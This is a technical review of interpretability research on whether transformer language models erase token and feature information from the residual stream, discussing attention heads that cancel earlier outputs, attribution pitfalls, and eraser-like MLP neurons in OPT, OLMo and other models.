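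Match rates are far lower in transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, where *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2–3% of features match one in the neighbouring layer. Different SAE dictionaries can also lead to different causal conclusions. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single-word feature, they found lasting damage to the model's score for that word with some SAE families, but with the LlamaScope family the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time. Experiments that test for erasure by deleting or restoring a dictionary feature should therefore try more than one dictionary.

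In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) try to find where each feature comes from. They compare each feature in the residual stream after a layer with the features of the stream before that layer, of the attention output and of the MLP output. If only the earlier stream contains a close match, the layer has probably passed the feature on unchanged. If only the attention or MLP output contains one, the feature is probably new. If both the earlier stream and one of these outputs contain a match, the layer has probably modified the feature.

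In Gemma 2 2B, the largest group was "From nowhere", features for which none of the matched candidates was active. Laptev and colleagues suspect that matching errors or sporadic activity explain this group. When they tested the matches by removing a feature's predecessor, the feature often switched off. But in many cases it was just as likely to stay active with no matched source, so the method misses some causes. Towards the end of the model, more features came from the earlier residual stream alone and fewer from the MLPs.

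The matching starts from later features and looks for their predecessors, so it can't count disappearances, because a feature that ends in layer 10 is not the predecessor of any later feature. The meaning can also change along a chain of matches. For example, a layer-12 feature for mentions of London traces back to features about fashion in earlier layers. One could describe this as the fashion feature surviving or as the London feature replacing it.

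Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2024, are dictionaries trained on several layers at once, so features don't have to be matched across layers afterward. Each feature has its own direction in each layer, so a feature that changes direction between layers still counts as the same feature and isn't mistaken for one that disappeared. But this also hides the fact that the model must subtract the feature from its old direction to move it.

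Counting features instead of following each one doesn't settle whether they disappear either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread across an SAE's dictionary. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, this number peaks in the early MLPs and then declines. But it can decline just because activity becomes less even. Four equally strong features count as 4, but if one becomes ten times as strong as the others, the effective number drops to 2.2 even though no feature has disappeared.

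### The input survives

Even when probes can no longer detect a feature, the full text can in principle still be recovered from the residual stream. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce exactly the same vector at the last position.

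The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of any two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. The model's operations are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It can't be zero for all weights, because one can choose weights by hand that give the prompts different final vectors, for example by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore give them different final vectors with probability 1. Gradient descent preserves this, since a finite number of training steps almost surely doesn't move the weights into a set with no volume.

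Nikolaou and colleagues looked for exceptions by comparing the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models, and found no two that were identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The stream itself usually gets longer with depth, and later layers add new differences between prompts, so this growth doesn't mean that the input becomes easier to read.

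They also recovered prompts in practice, using an algorithm that starts at the first position, tries candidate tokens until the model produces the observed vector, and then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it reconstructed every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 small. The algorithm needs the vectors at all positions of a layer. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem in GPT-2, also attributes the difficulty to the computation, since there is only one correct answer.

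None of this rules out erasure. If an eraser removes 99.9% of a feature, the remaining 0.1% can still distinguish two prompts, and the algorithm can use it. Even if an eraser removes the feature completely, whatever the model has already computed from that feature remains. At the last token of "Star Wars", a model could delete every trace of the separate tokens and still represent the film, from which one could infer them. To give two prompts the same representation, a model would have to remove the original difference and everything that later layers had computed from it.

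Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not why a probe fails. That is right about the prompt as a whole, but the theorem doesn't establish how the stream represents any particular feature. A neuron reads the stream much as a linear probe does, and it can't search the vocabulary for a token that reproduces the vector. Whether a feature has been erased therefore depends more on what later components can read than on what an outside algorithm can reconstruct.

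### Present but unreadable

A linear probe can fail completely on information that is fully present. Let f and g be two independent features, each either 1 or −1, which the stream stores in separate entries as (f, g). A probe reads f from the first entry. Now suppose that a later layer replaces the first entry with the product fg, so that the stream contains (fg, g):

| f | g | Stream afterwards |
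|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (1, −1) |

The two cases with f = 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, and the two with f = −1 at the other corners, so no straight line separates the two pairs. f is also uncorrelated with either entry. The entries still determine f, because their product is fg · g = f. An MLP layer with a few neurons could compute this product and make f readable again, but a single neuron that reads the stream directly could not.

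This is a form of re-encoding in which the model has moved the feature into a combination of other features. A linear probe trained separately at each layer would adapt to a simple rotation of the whole stream, but not to this kind of re-encoding.

The methods therefore react differently to the possible causes of fading.

| Measurement | Erasure | Burial | Re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters and nearest neighbours | Falls | Falls | Unaffected by a rotation of the whole stream; other changes can lower it |
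| Linear probe trained at each layer | Falls | Falls only if other features drown out the signal | Falls if the new form isn't linear or differs between positions |
| Matching of dictionary features | May fall | May fall once the SAE ignores the feature | Usually falls |
| Exact recovery of the input | Usually still possible | Still possible | Still possible |

Token identity fades whether it is measured by distances between vectors or by linear probes, and a uniform rotation can't explain either result. Burial easily explains the distance result but fits less well with the abrupt drop in probe accuracy at the ends of words, since the stream would have to grow very quickly at just those positions or fill with features that interfere with the probe. Local re-encoding and erasure both remain good explanations of that drop. The two findings come from very different models, so combining them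 gives only weak evidence.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined the outputs of individual neurons to see whether a token's identity ends up "buried" or the model explicitly removes it. A feature can fade from the residual stream in either case, because the stream is the sum of all the components' outputs. Telling the two apart requires checking whether any component subtracted the feature and, if so, whether the information reappeared in another direction.

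This requires knowing the feature's direction exactly, but a probe or an SAE only estimates it. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking an attention head's output, which they can record directly.

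## Do attention heads erase what earlier heads wrote?

Attention heads erase what earlier heads wrote in at least one small model, GELU-4L. Janiak and colleagues found six heads in this model that together remove most of what an earlier head wrote. The model has four layers with eight attention heads each, and its residual stream has 512 dimensions. The study first appeared on the Alignment Forum in August 2023, and a workshop on interpreting neural networks published a revised version in November 2024.

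### Six heads against one

Using 300 random samples of the model's training data, Janiak and colleagues tested every attention head and MLP layer. They took each component's output as b and computed its projection ratio with the residual stream at every later stage, which shows how much of b is left. The most interesting results came from L0H2, head 2 in layer 0 (both counts start at zero). The ratio is close to 0 before this head writes, rises to about 1 when it does, and stays there through the rest of layer 0 and all of layer 1. It falls to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 have written.

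They then computed the ratio for each later component's output, still with L0H2's output as b. (One sentence in the published methods swaps the two vectors, but the results only make sense in this order.) Six of the eight heads in layer 2 (2 to 7) consistently have negative ratios, which means they remove part of b. The ratio for their summed output has a median of −0.907, so together they typically remove 90.7% of b, an average of about 15% per head.

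The removal isn't very precise. The middle half of the cases falls between −0.700 and −1.128. In a quarter of cases, the heads leave at least 30% of b, and in another quarter, they subtract at least 12.8% too much, which leaves a vector pointing the opposite way. In the forum version, Janiak and colleagues suggest that most of this spread comes from differences between positions in the text rather than between texts.

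The fall in the ratio rules out burial, but the six heads could also have caused it by writing the same fixed vector on every input. For the causal test, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the heads' value input, the copy of the stream to which a head applies W_OV. The heads compute their attention patterns from a separate copy, so those patterns did not change, but the value input no longer contained b.

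With this change, 0.91 of b remained after layer 2's attention, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The median ratio of the individual heads moved close to zero. The paper attributes around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 to the direct path from L0H2 to these heads. If the ratio had been exactly 1 before layer 2, the share would be 0.79/0.88, or about 90%. The ratio also falls after layer 2, which suggests that later components contribute to the erasure, but the paper doesn't trace them.

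This is good evidence that the heads read L0H2's output and subtract it. It is weaker evidence that the model erased a feature under the full definition, because the experiments don't show which components use the vector before layer 2, and nobody trained a probe to check whether the same information survives in other directions.

### How a head cancels a vector at its own position

A head mostly brings in information from other positions, so it isn't obvious how it could subtract the right vector from its own. Let b_j be what L0H2 wrote at position j, and suppose that a later head's W_OV turns each of these vectors into −c times itself, where c is a positive number that already allows for layer normalisation. With attention weights a_i1 to a_ii, the head then adds the following at position i:

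−c (a_i1 b_1 + a_i2 b_2 + … + a_ii b_i)

The proportion of b_i that this removes is

c (a_i1 s_1 + a_i2 s_2 + … + a_ii)

where s_j is the projection ratio of b_j onto b_i, a measure of how similar the vectors at the two positions are. This can come close to 1 either because the head attends almost entirely to its own position or because L0H2 wrote nearly the same vector everywhere the head attends.

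Suppose c is 1 and a head puts 10% of its attention on its own position. If the vectors at the other positions have a ratio of 0.95 with b_i, the head removes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95, or 95.5%, of b_i. If they are at right angles to b_i, it removes only 10%. It also adds the negative of a weighted sum of the other positions' vectors, which creates new interference.

L0H2 probably writes similar vectors at neighbouring positions. In the forum version, Janiak and colleagues write that its function is not totally clear but that it resembles a head that carries positional information. When they gave it unrelated text of the same length, its measured contribution to the output hardly changed, which is expected if it depends on position rather than on the words. If its output also changes slowly along the text, the layer 2 heads can attend to almost any nearby token and still subtract roughly the right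 vector.

This explanation is an inference, because the study doesn't report where the six heads attend or how similar L0H2's outputs are at different positions. The causal test can't settle it, because it removes L0H2's output at all positions. Removing the output only at the current position would show whether the six heads rely on attending to that position.

A feature that is specific to one token would be harder for a head to remove. Suppose an early head writes "the previous token was *Star*" at the token "Wars". At the next position, it writes "the previous token was *Wars*", which is a different vector. A later head that spreads its attention over both positions would subtract a mixture of the two vectors and cancel neither. To erase the feature, it would have to attend almost entirely to its own position, like the heads that Elhage and colleagues noticed.

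The architecture allows a later head to erase what an earlier head wrote. With eight heads and 512 dimensions, each head would normally work in 64 dimensions, so everything an early head can write lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. A single later head of the same size could in principle erase everything in that subspace, including anything other components had written there. Erasing is easier for an MLP because it reads only its own position. The GELU-4L results therefore support the claim that heads can erase a vector that neighbouring positions share, but they provide little evidence about whether heads erase the identity of a particular token.

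If most of L0H2's output is the same at every position in every text, the heads could bring the projection ratio close to 0 by removing only that constant part, which carries no information about the text. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) avoids this problem by subtracting each layer's average output over all tokens before measuring how adjacent layers write against each other. In two of the paper's models, subtracting the average changes whether adjacent layers appear to cancel or reinforce each other.

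The causal test has a related weakness because it sets L0H2's output to zero. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) warns that zero ablation can mislead because it puts the model in a state outside its normal range. The usual remedy is to replace the component's output with its output on another text. If L0H2's replacement output came from the same position, it would hardly differ from the original, and the heads would still erase it. It would be more informative to use the output from a distant position and check whether the heads subtract the new vector instead of the old one.

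### What this means for direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is only reliable if a component's output lasts to the end of the model, and most of L0H2's output doesn't. Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, and for each token they wrote a prompt that the model would naturally complete with it.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
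|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition that breaks off after "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

Attribution suggests that L0H2 helps the model choose the right token in all four prompts. In the first, for example, it appears to raise "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced L0H2's input with 300 unrelated texts, it appeared to raise "bottom" just as much. They did the same with the four other heads that had the highest attributions on these prompts, and those attributions changed greatly.

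Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that L0H2 doesn't use the prompt to work out the answer. A head that raised the score of "bottom" by the same amount in every text would still contribute. The stronger reason to distrust the attribution is that later heads subtract most of the vector it is based on.

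A second experiment measures how much this subtraction affects the output. At every position in 30 training samples, the researchers took the model's two most likely next tokens and computed L0H2's attribution to the difference between their logits. They compared it with the attribution of the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on L0H2. To isolate this part, they took the erasing heads' output in a normal run and subtracted their output in a run without L0H2's vector.

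The two attributions have a correlation of −0.702, and the line of best fit has a slope of −0.613. On average, the heads cancel about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution, compared with 90.7% for the vector as a whole. One possible reason is that the projection ratio mostly reflects the largest parts of b, while the choice between two tokens may depend on smaller parts that the heads remove less thoroughly.

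Janiak and colleagues also report a correlation of only −0.159 in the forum version, using the heads' entire output. The heads do other things besides erasing, which adds variation to their attribution unrelated to L0H2. When Janiak and colleagues used only the part of the output that depends on L0H2, the correlation in that version was −0.716.

The ratio of these two correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the heads' output is erasure. If the rest of the output is uncorrelated with L0H2's attribution, including it multiplies the correlation by the ratio of the erasing part's standard deviation to the whole output's. That ratio is 0.159/0.716, or 22%, so the erasing part has about 5% of the whole output's variance. By this estimate, erasing L0H2's vector is a small part of what the six heads contribute to the choice between the top two tokens.

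Attribution approximates a head's direct effect on a logit, but researchers often want to know its total effect. Suppose L0H2's output raises a logit by 1 and the later heads lower it by 0.6 in response. If an experimenter removes L0H2's vector from the final residual stream only, the logit falls by 1, as attribution predicts. This is the direct effect. If the experimenter removes the vector where L0H2 writes it, the later heads' 0.6 reduction disappears too, so the logit falls by only 0.4, which is the total effect.

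In the same example, the model can seem to repair itself. Deleting L0H2 causes a drop of only 0.4, although attribution predicted a drop of 1. The drop is smaller because other components no longer subtract 0.6, not because they replace what L0H2 wrote. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this "anti-erasure" and finds that small sets of MLP neurons contribute to self-repair in this way.

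A later head can even reverse the sign of the total effect, which *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists among the errors of such scores. If the heads subtract 1.13 times what L0H2 wrote, L0H2 slightly lowers the probability of a token it seems to promote. In GELU-4L, the heads subtract at least this much in a quarter of cases.

Layer normalisation causes a separate error, because removing a component's output from the final residual stream also changes the number by which the model divides the rest. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), attribution estimates of attention heads' direct effects were off by 49% on average in a model with normalisation, but exact in models without it. Removing normalisation wouldn't help identify erasure, since even an exact direct effect leaves out how later heads respond.

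Janiak and colleagues recommend testing a head on prompts with different correct answers. A head that always favours "bottom" appears to help when "bottom" is right and to harm when "top" is right, so averaging over both kinds of prompt largely removes the spurious result. They also recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's output during the run and recomputes everything after it.

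### The search for larger examples

Janiak and colleagues stress that they studied a single model and a specific head. As of October 2026, no one appears to have repeated the full experiment in a larger model, which would mean identifying a head, finding later heads that remove its output, and showing that they remove it because they read it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites the result without testing it. Several other studies report components that counteract each other in larger models, but none demonstrates all three steps.

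Opposing contributions are common. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that, across 18 models, the contributions that lower the predicted token's logit add up to a median of seven times the net contribution. Erasure would produce this opposition, but so would components that respond independently to conflicting evidence about the next token. The paper also reports an experiment that installed new vectors at different depths of a twelve-layer model. Vectors written before the second layer kept only a tenth of their direction at the output, while those written in the last third kept up to eight tenths. This fits what happened to L0H2's output, although burial and rotation would also weaken early vectors the most.

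Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used ten maths word problems to measure the cosine similarity between what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B writes and the residual stream it adds to. The similarity is mostly positive for a short early phase, then tends to be negative for the rest of the first half of the model, which they describe as erasing. It turns positive again around the middle. But the stream is the sum of everything written so far, so a negative similarity doesn't identify what a layer subtracts or which component wrote it. Csordás et al. caution that their interpretation may not carry over to features in superposition, and that the measure misses new features that a layer writes while erasing old ones.

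Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues was closer to the GELU-4L test. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of each later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. This shows which layers respond to which earlier ones, but it measures only the size of the change, so a layer that uses an earlier output can look the same as one that cancels it. Projecting the change onto the earlier output would distinguish the two.

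The closest study of individual heads in larger models is Wang's *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), which examined Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled examples and label a fifth. Some heads, which Wang calls "writers", support the correct label, while others, called "cancellers", suppress it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In 23 of 27 cases, a canceller had a writer in an earlier layer, so it could in principle have been erasing that writer's output.

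Wang defines the two groups by their effects on the answer and doesn't test whether cancellers respond to writers, but the results allow a rough check. If the cancellers only subtracted what the writers wrote, removing both groups would have the same effect as removing the writers alone, because the cancellers would have nothing left to subtract. If the groups act independently, the effect of removing both should be the sum of the separate effects. The table shows how each removal changes the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one, in nats.

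| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Sum of the two | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical rule, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Hierarchical rule, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
| Hierarchical rule, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Modular rule, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.23 | −0.14 |
| Modular rule, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| Modular rule, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

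In all six cases, removing both the writers and the cancellers has an effect much closer to the sum of their separate effects than to the effect of removing the writers alone. So the cancellers in these tasks mostly don't seem to be erasing the writers' output, though they may be erasing something else. They are more like heads that lower the score of a token they attend to, such as the one in GPT-2 small that *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes.

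A later layer can also oppose an earlier one to correct it. In a toy transformer that predicts the next vector in a sequence, the heads in layer 0 write towards the right answer and those in layer 2 write against it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) hypothesizes that the layer 0 heads overestimate the answer and the layer 2 heads correct the excess. If so, the later heads are adjusting a result that the model still needs.

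Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the closest large-scale equivalent of the causal test. In sixteen models, most with up to 8 billion parameters, they removed the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input and measured how much less the MLP then wrote in the opposite direction to that output. They found that the MLP subtracts part of the previous layer's output in most of these models. They did not intervene on attention this way, but they measured how far its output points along what the previous layer wrote. That figure stayed within 0.031 of zero throughout the training of OLMo-1B, on a scale where −1 would mean complete removal. The average could be this close to zero even if a few heads erase, provided other heads reinforce the same vectors.

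Their study also includes a control that the GELU-4L experiment lacks. They measured how strongly the MLP writes against the same layer's output from a different token. In all ten models with gated neurons, this effect was larger than for the output actually present, so the MLPs weren't singling out what the previous layer had just written. The heads in GELU-4L are probably somewhat selective, since L0H2 stood out in a search of every component, but nobody has checked whether the six heads would subtract an unrelated vector of the same size just as strongly.

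## Are there neurons whose job is to erase?

Trained language models contain thousands of neurons whose weights suit them to erasing features, but few experiments show that these neurons remove a particular feature. In models with gated neurons, most of the subtraction that researchers have measured comes from neurons whose weights look suited to amplifying features.

### What an eraser neuron looks like in the weights

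Let u again be a direction of length 1. A ReLU neuron with input weights u and output weights −cu shrinks a feature αu only when α is positive. Shrinking the feature when α is negative takes a second neuron, with input weights −u and output weights cu.

One gated neuron can clear both signs. It adds g(w_gate · x)(w_in · x)w_out to the stream. If G is the gate value g(w_gate · x), and if w_in = u and w_out = −cu, the neuron adds −cGαu and leaves

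(1 − cG)αu

The share that remains depends on the sign of G but not on the sign of α. The table shows what happens to a feature that starts at 3 or −3. The removal strength is c for the ReLU neuron and cG for the gated one.

| Removal strength | ReLU, from 3 | ReLU, from −3 | Gated, from 3 | Gated, from −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (partial removal) | 1.8 | −3 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| 1 (full removal) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
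| 1.6 (overshoot) | −1.8 | −3 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 (larger overshoot) | −4.5 | −3 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| −0.2 (gate value below zero) | – | – | 3.6 | −3.6 |

Above a strength of 2, the neuron makes the feature larger than it was before. In the last row, the same weights that normally shrink the feature make it grow, which can happen in real models because the usual gate functions, SiLU and GELU, are slightly negative for negative inputs. SiLU's minimum is about −0.278 and GELU's is about −0.170.

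The removal strength is the same for features of every size only if the gate doesn't respond to u. Suppose the gate weights also point along u, the gate passes positive values unchanged, and c is 0.5. A feature of size 1 then becomes 0.5, a feature of size 2 becomes 0, and a feature of size 4 becomes −4.

Ungated neurons have a similar problem when they respond only to strong inputs. In OPT and GPT-2, each neuron adds a constant bias before applying the activation function. With a bias of −2, a ReLU neuron outputs zero until the feature's size exceeds 2. At size 3 its activation is 1, so it needs c = 3 to remove the feature completely. With the same c, it subtracts 6 from a feature of size 4 and leaves −2. A neuron that responds only above a threshold can therefore remove a feature accurately only if the feature nearly always has the same size. The current token's embedding is a good candidate,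 at least in the first layers, because the model looks up the same vector every time the token occurs.

Real input and output weights are rarely exact opposites and don't have length 1. The share of the component along w_in that a gated neuron removes is then

−G (w_in · w_out) / σ

where σ is the number by which normalisation divides the stream. For vectors of the same length, a weaker cosine between w_in and w_out reduces this share, and it also means that the neuron writes more of something else. At −0.5, it writes about 1.7 units at right angles to w_in for every unit it removes. Nor does one neuron have to do all the work, since ten neurons that each remove 10% of the original feature clear it together. An accurate estimate of how much a layer removes has to add up all its neurons.

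### Token detectors in OPT

The best-known candidates for eraser neurons come from OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita and colleagues examined versions with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive. An active neuron therefore always writes in the direction set by its output weights.

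Voita and colleagues recorded which tokens activate each neuron in the lower half of each model, using more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, forum posts, code and other text. They selected neurons for which five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of activations. For each neuron, they then kept only the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the times they occur. If those tokens accounted for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, they called the neuron a token detector. Such a neuron almost always fires on its own tokens and hardly ever on others, whatever the preceding text. Its tokens are usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", with and without a space in front.

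The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million MLP neurons. Together they cover more than 10,000 tokens, but no layer covers more than about 1,500, and each layer's tokens mostly differ from those of the layers below. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception. It normalises the stream after each attention or MLP block instead of before, and its neurons respond to far less specific sets of tokens.

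To interpret what a detector writes, Voita and colleagues took the dot product of its output weights with every token's unembedding vector, which is negative for tokens whose scores the neuron lowers. The highest results were often plausible next tokens, such as "patterns" and "conditions" for the "weather" detector, while the lowest were often the detector's own triggers. For example, the seven lowest results for a "school" detector in layer 10 are all forms of "school". Over 80% of token detectors write in a direction that points away from their triggers. The researchers conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token's identity instead of letting later additions obscure it.

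If the signs were random, about half the detectors would point away from their triggers, so 80% is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the published examples are less clear than the one for "school". The "weather" detector lowers two unrelated word fragments, "bart" and "antry", slightly more than it lowers "weather". For a detector of "he", "him" and "himself", the four tokens it lowers most are all forms of "his", which is not among its listed triggers. A stricter baseline would be how often the same neurons point away from equally common tokens that don't trigger them. If these layers tend to lower common words in general, many detectors would lower their own triggers along with other common words.

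### Removing a token or refusing to repeat it

The unembedding vectors relate to the model's predictions, but the claim about removal is about its input. Whether these vectors are evidence about the input depends on how the model represents tokens.

Many models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score next tokens. If OPT does this, the stream at "weather" starts with the same vector that raises the score of "weather" as the next token. Let this vector be e, with length 1, and suppose a detector adds −0.6e. The amount of the embedding left in the stream falls from 1 to 0.4, and so does the token's score, because both are the dot product of the stream with e. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so even if the stream had unlimited room, training could favour this subtraction just to stop the model from predicting the current token again.

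The evidence for removal is weaker if OPT uses separate matrices to embed tokens and to predict them, because a detector could then suppress the prediction of "weather" without removing the word's embedding. Comparing the detector's output weights with the token's embedding would be a more direct test. Even that test could miss the token's identity in higher layers, where earlier components may already have moved it to other directions.

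Reading a neuron's weights through the vocabulary reveals some of what they encode. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) divides a neuron's weight vector into parts, called channels, each with its own set of tokens. To test a channel, the researchers gave a model three examples of repeating a word, then inserted the neuron's output vector as the next item to repeat. When they first removed the channel from the vector, the model produced that channel's tokens 87–90% less often, and when they instead removed a different channel of the same neuron, it produced them 14–24% more often. So models can decode these tokens from the output weights. But the test presents the vector by itself in an artificial prompt, and doesn't measure what the neuron changes when the model reads ordinary text.

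Voita and colleagues didn't silence any of the token detectors either, or measure how much of a token's identity was left after the detectors had written. Silencing the "weather" detectors and checking whether the word's embedding then survives into higher layers would settle both points. The experimenter would also have to check whether the model becomes more likely to write "weather weather". If only the repetition changed, that would be evidence against the detectors removing the embedding.

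Even if every detector removes its token, the detectors don't explain the general loss of token identity with depth, because roughly four in five of the about 50,000 tokens in OPT's vocabulary have no detector. The tokens with detectors may make up a larger share of text than of the vocabulary, and neurons that respond to dozens of tokens could remove identities without meeting the strict definition of a detector. *Neurons in Large Language Models* doesn't estimate that share or how much those neurons remove.

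In a broader test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured whether the MLPs of OPT-1.3B, a smaller model, subtract what the previous layer wrote, and found that on average they don't. This doesn't contradict the 80% figure, because token detectors are inactive at most positions and the test tracked the outputs of layers, not the embeddings of tokens. But it suggests that subtraction is not typical of OPT's neurons.

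### Enrichment and depletion in gated models

Gerstner and Schütze used only the weights to classify every neuron in 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. An "enrichment" neuron writes in roughly the direction it reads, and a "depletion" neuron writes in roughly the opposite direction. They count two weight vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity is above 0.5 and as opposed if it is below −0.5. They call an enrichment or depletion neuron "conditional" if its output weights are aligned with or opposed to its input weights but not its gate weights, because the gate then responds to a different direction.

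The table gives the counts for OLMo-7B, including neurons that Gerstner and Schütze list as atypical members of a class.

| Class | Output and input weights | Output and gate weights | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned | Aligned or opposed | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned | Neither | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposed | Aligned or opposed | 847 | 0.2% |
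| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Neither | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | Neither | Aligned or opposed | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Neither | Neither | 192,377 | 54.6% |

Chance can't explain the depletion neurons. In the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo-7B's stream, the cosine of two random vectors typically differs from zero by about 0.016. A cosine of −0.5 is 32 times as far from zero, so a model with random weights should have no depletion neurons. Trained weights are probably concentrated in some directions, which makes large cosines more common. But even if a layer used only 100 directions, chance would produce fewer than one depletion neuron among the model's 352,256, and OLMo-7B has 13,330. Pairing each neuron's input weights with the output weights of another neuron in the same layer would give a more realistic baseline than either calculation.

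Enrichment neurons nevertheless outnumber depletion neurons by about nine to one. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons are outside the orthogonal output class, and more than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Conditional enrichment neurons are most common in the early and middle layers. Across the models, the median cosine between input and output weights is positive in those layers and negative in the last ones, where depletion becomes more common.

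In older, ungated models the order seems to be reversed. Gerstner and Schütze report that *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which examined several replications of GPT-2, found neurons with opposed weights mostly in earlier layers. The token detectors in OPT are also in the lower half of the layers, although nobody has checked whether their input and output weights are opposed.

A depletion neuron's layer is a clue to its purpose. A neuron that frees space for later computation is most useful when many layers follow. In the last layer, only the unembedding uses the result, so a depletion neuron there can help only by changing the prediction. The output weights also suggest that many depletion neurons act on the prediction. Of the 243 typical depletion neurons in OLMo-7B, 73 strongly promote or suppress a narrow set of tokens, and 51 divide the vocabulary into tokens they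 raise and tokens they lower. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that late depletion neurons remove attributes that the next-token prediction doesn't directly need, and planned ablation experiments to test this.

Some models have depletion neurons in places that fit erasure better. In layer 9 of OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons (17%) are conditional depletion neurons. They come shortly after the layers with the most conditional enrichment neurons. They could be removing what those earlier neurons added, once the layers between have used it. One could first test this by checking whether their input weights match the output weights of the earlier enrichment neurons.

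### When a depletion neuron promotes a word

Case studies show that a neuron's class can be a poor description of what it does. Gerstner and Schütze looked at one neuron per class in the last four layers of OLMo-7B and searched 20 million tokens of training text for the places where each was most active.

Their depletion neuron, in the last layer, has an input-output cosine of −0.85 and concerns the word "again". When the stream contains evidence both for and against "again", the neuron lowers the word's score. Its strongest activations often occur where the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", so it may be keeping "again" from competing with a similar word that is correct. But after "once", where "again" is plausible, the neuron's gate value is slightly negative and it raises the score instead, as in the last row of the first table.

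The conditional depletion neuron, two layers earlier, has input weights that point roughly away from "these", and it responds to predictions such as "today" and "nowadays". When those predictions are present and "these" is absent, the neuron writes towards "these", perhaps because "these days" would also fit. Its strongest activation in this state is 12.8, compared with 2.2 in the opposite direction. Geometrically, the neuron is depleting a negative amount of "these", but in practice it mainly promotes a new word.

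Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they selected neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from late layers. Their examples therefore can't show how typical either behaviour is, and they provide no evidence about the middle layers. The examples do show that a neuron with opposed weights isn't necessarily an eraser. A neuron that reads u and writes −u erases only if earlier components wrote u. If they wrote −u, or if the neuron is responding to a feature that merely overlaps with u, it adds something instead.

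### Amplifiers that subtract when their gates are closed

Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that gated MLPs mostly subtract what they read instead of reinforcing it, even though enrichment neurons are so common. They trace the subtraction to slightly negative gate values.

An enrichment neuron with w_in = w_out = u amplifies the feature u when its gate is open and weakly erases it when the gate is closed. If the stream contains 2u and the input to the gate is 3, SiLU returns 2.86 and the neuron adds 5.7u. If the input is −1 instead, SiLU returns −0.27 and the neuron adds −0.54u, which removes 27% of the feature. Gates are closed for 62–83% of neuron-token pairs in the models studied.

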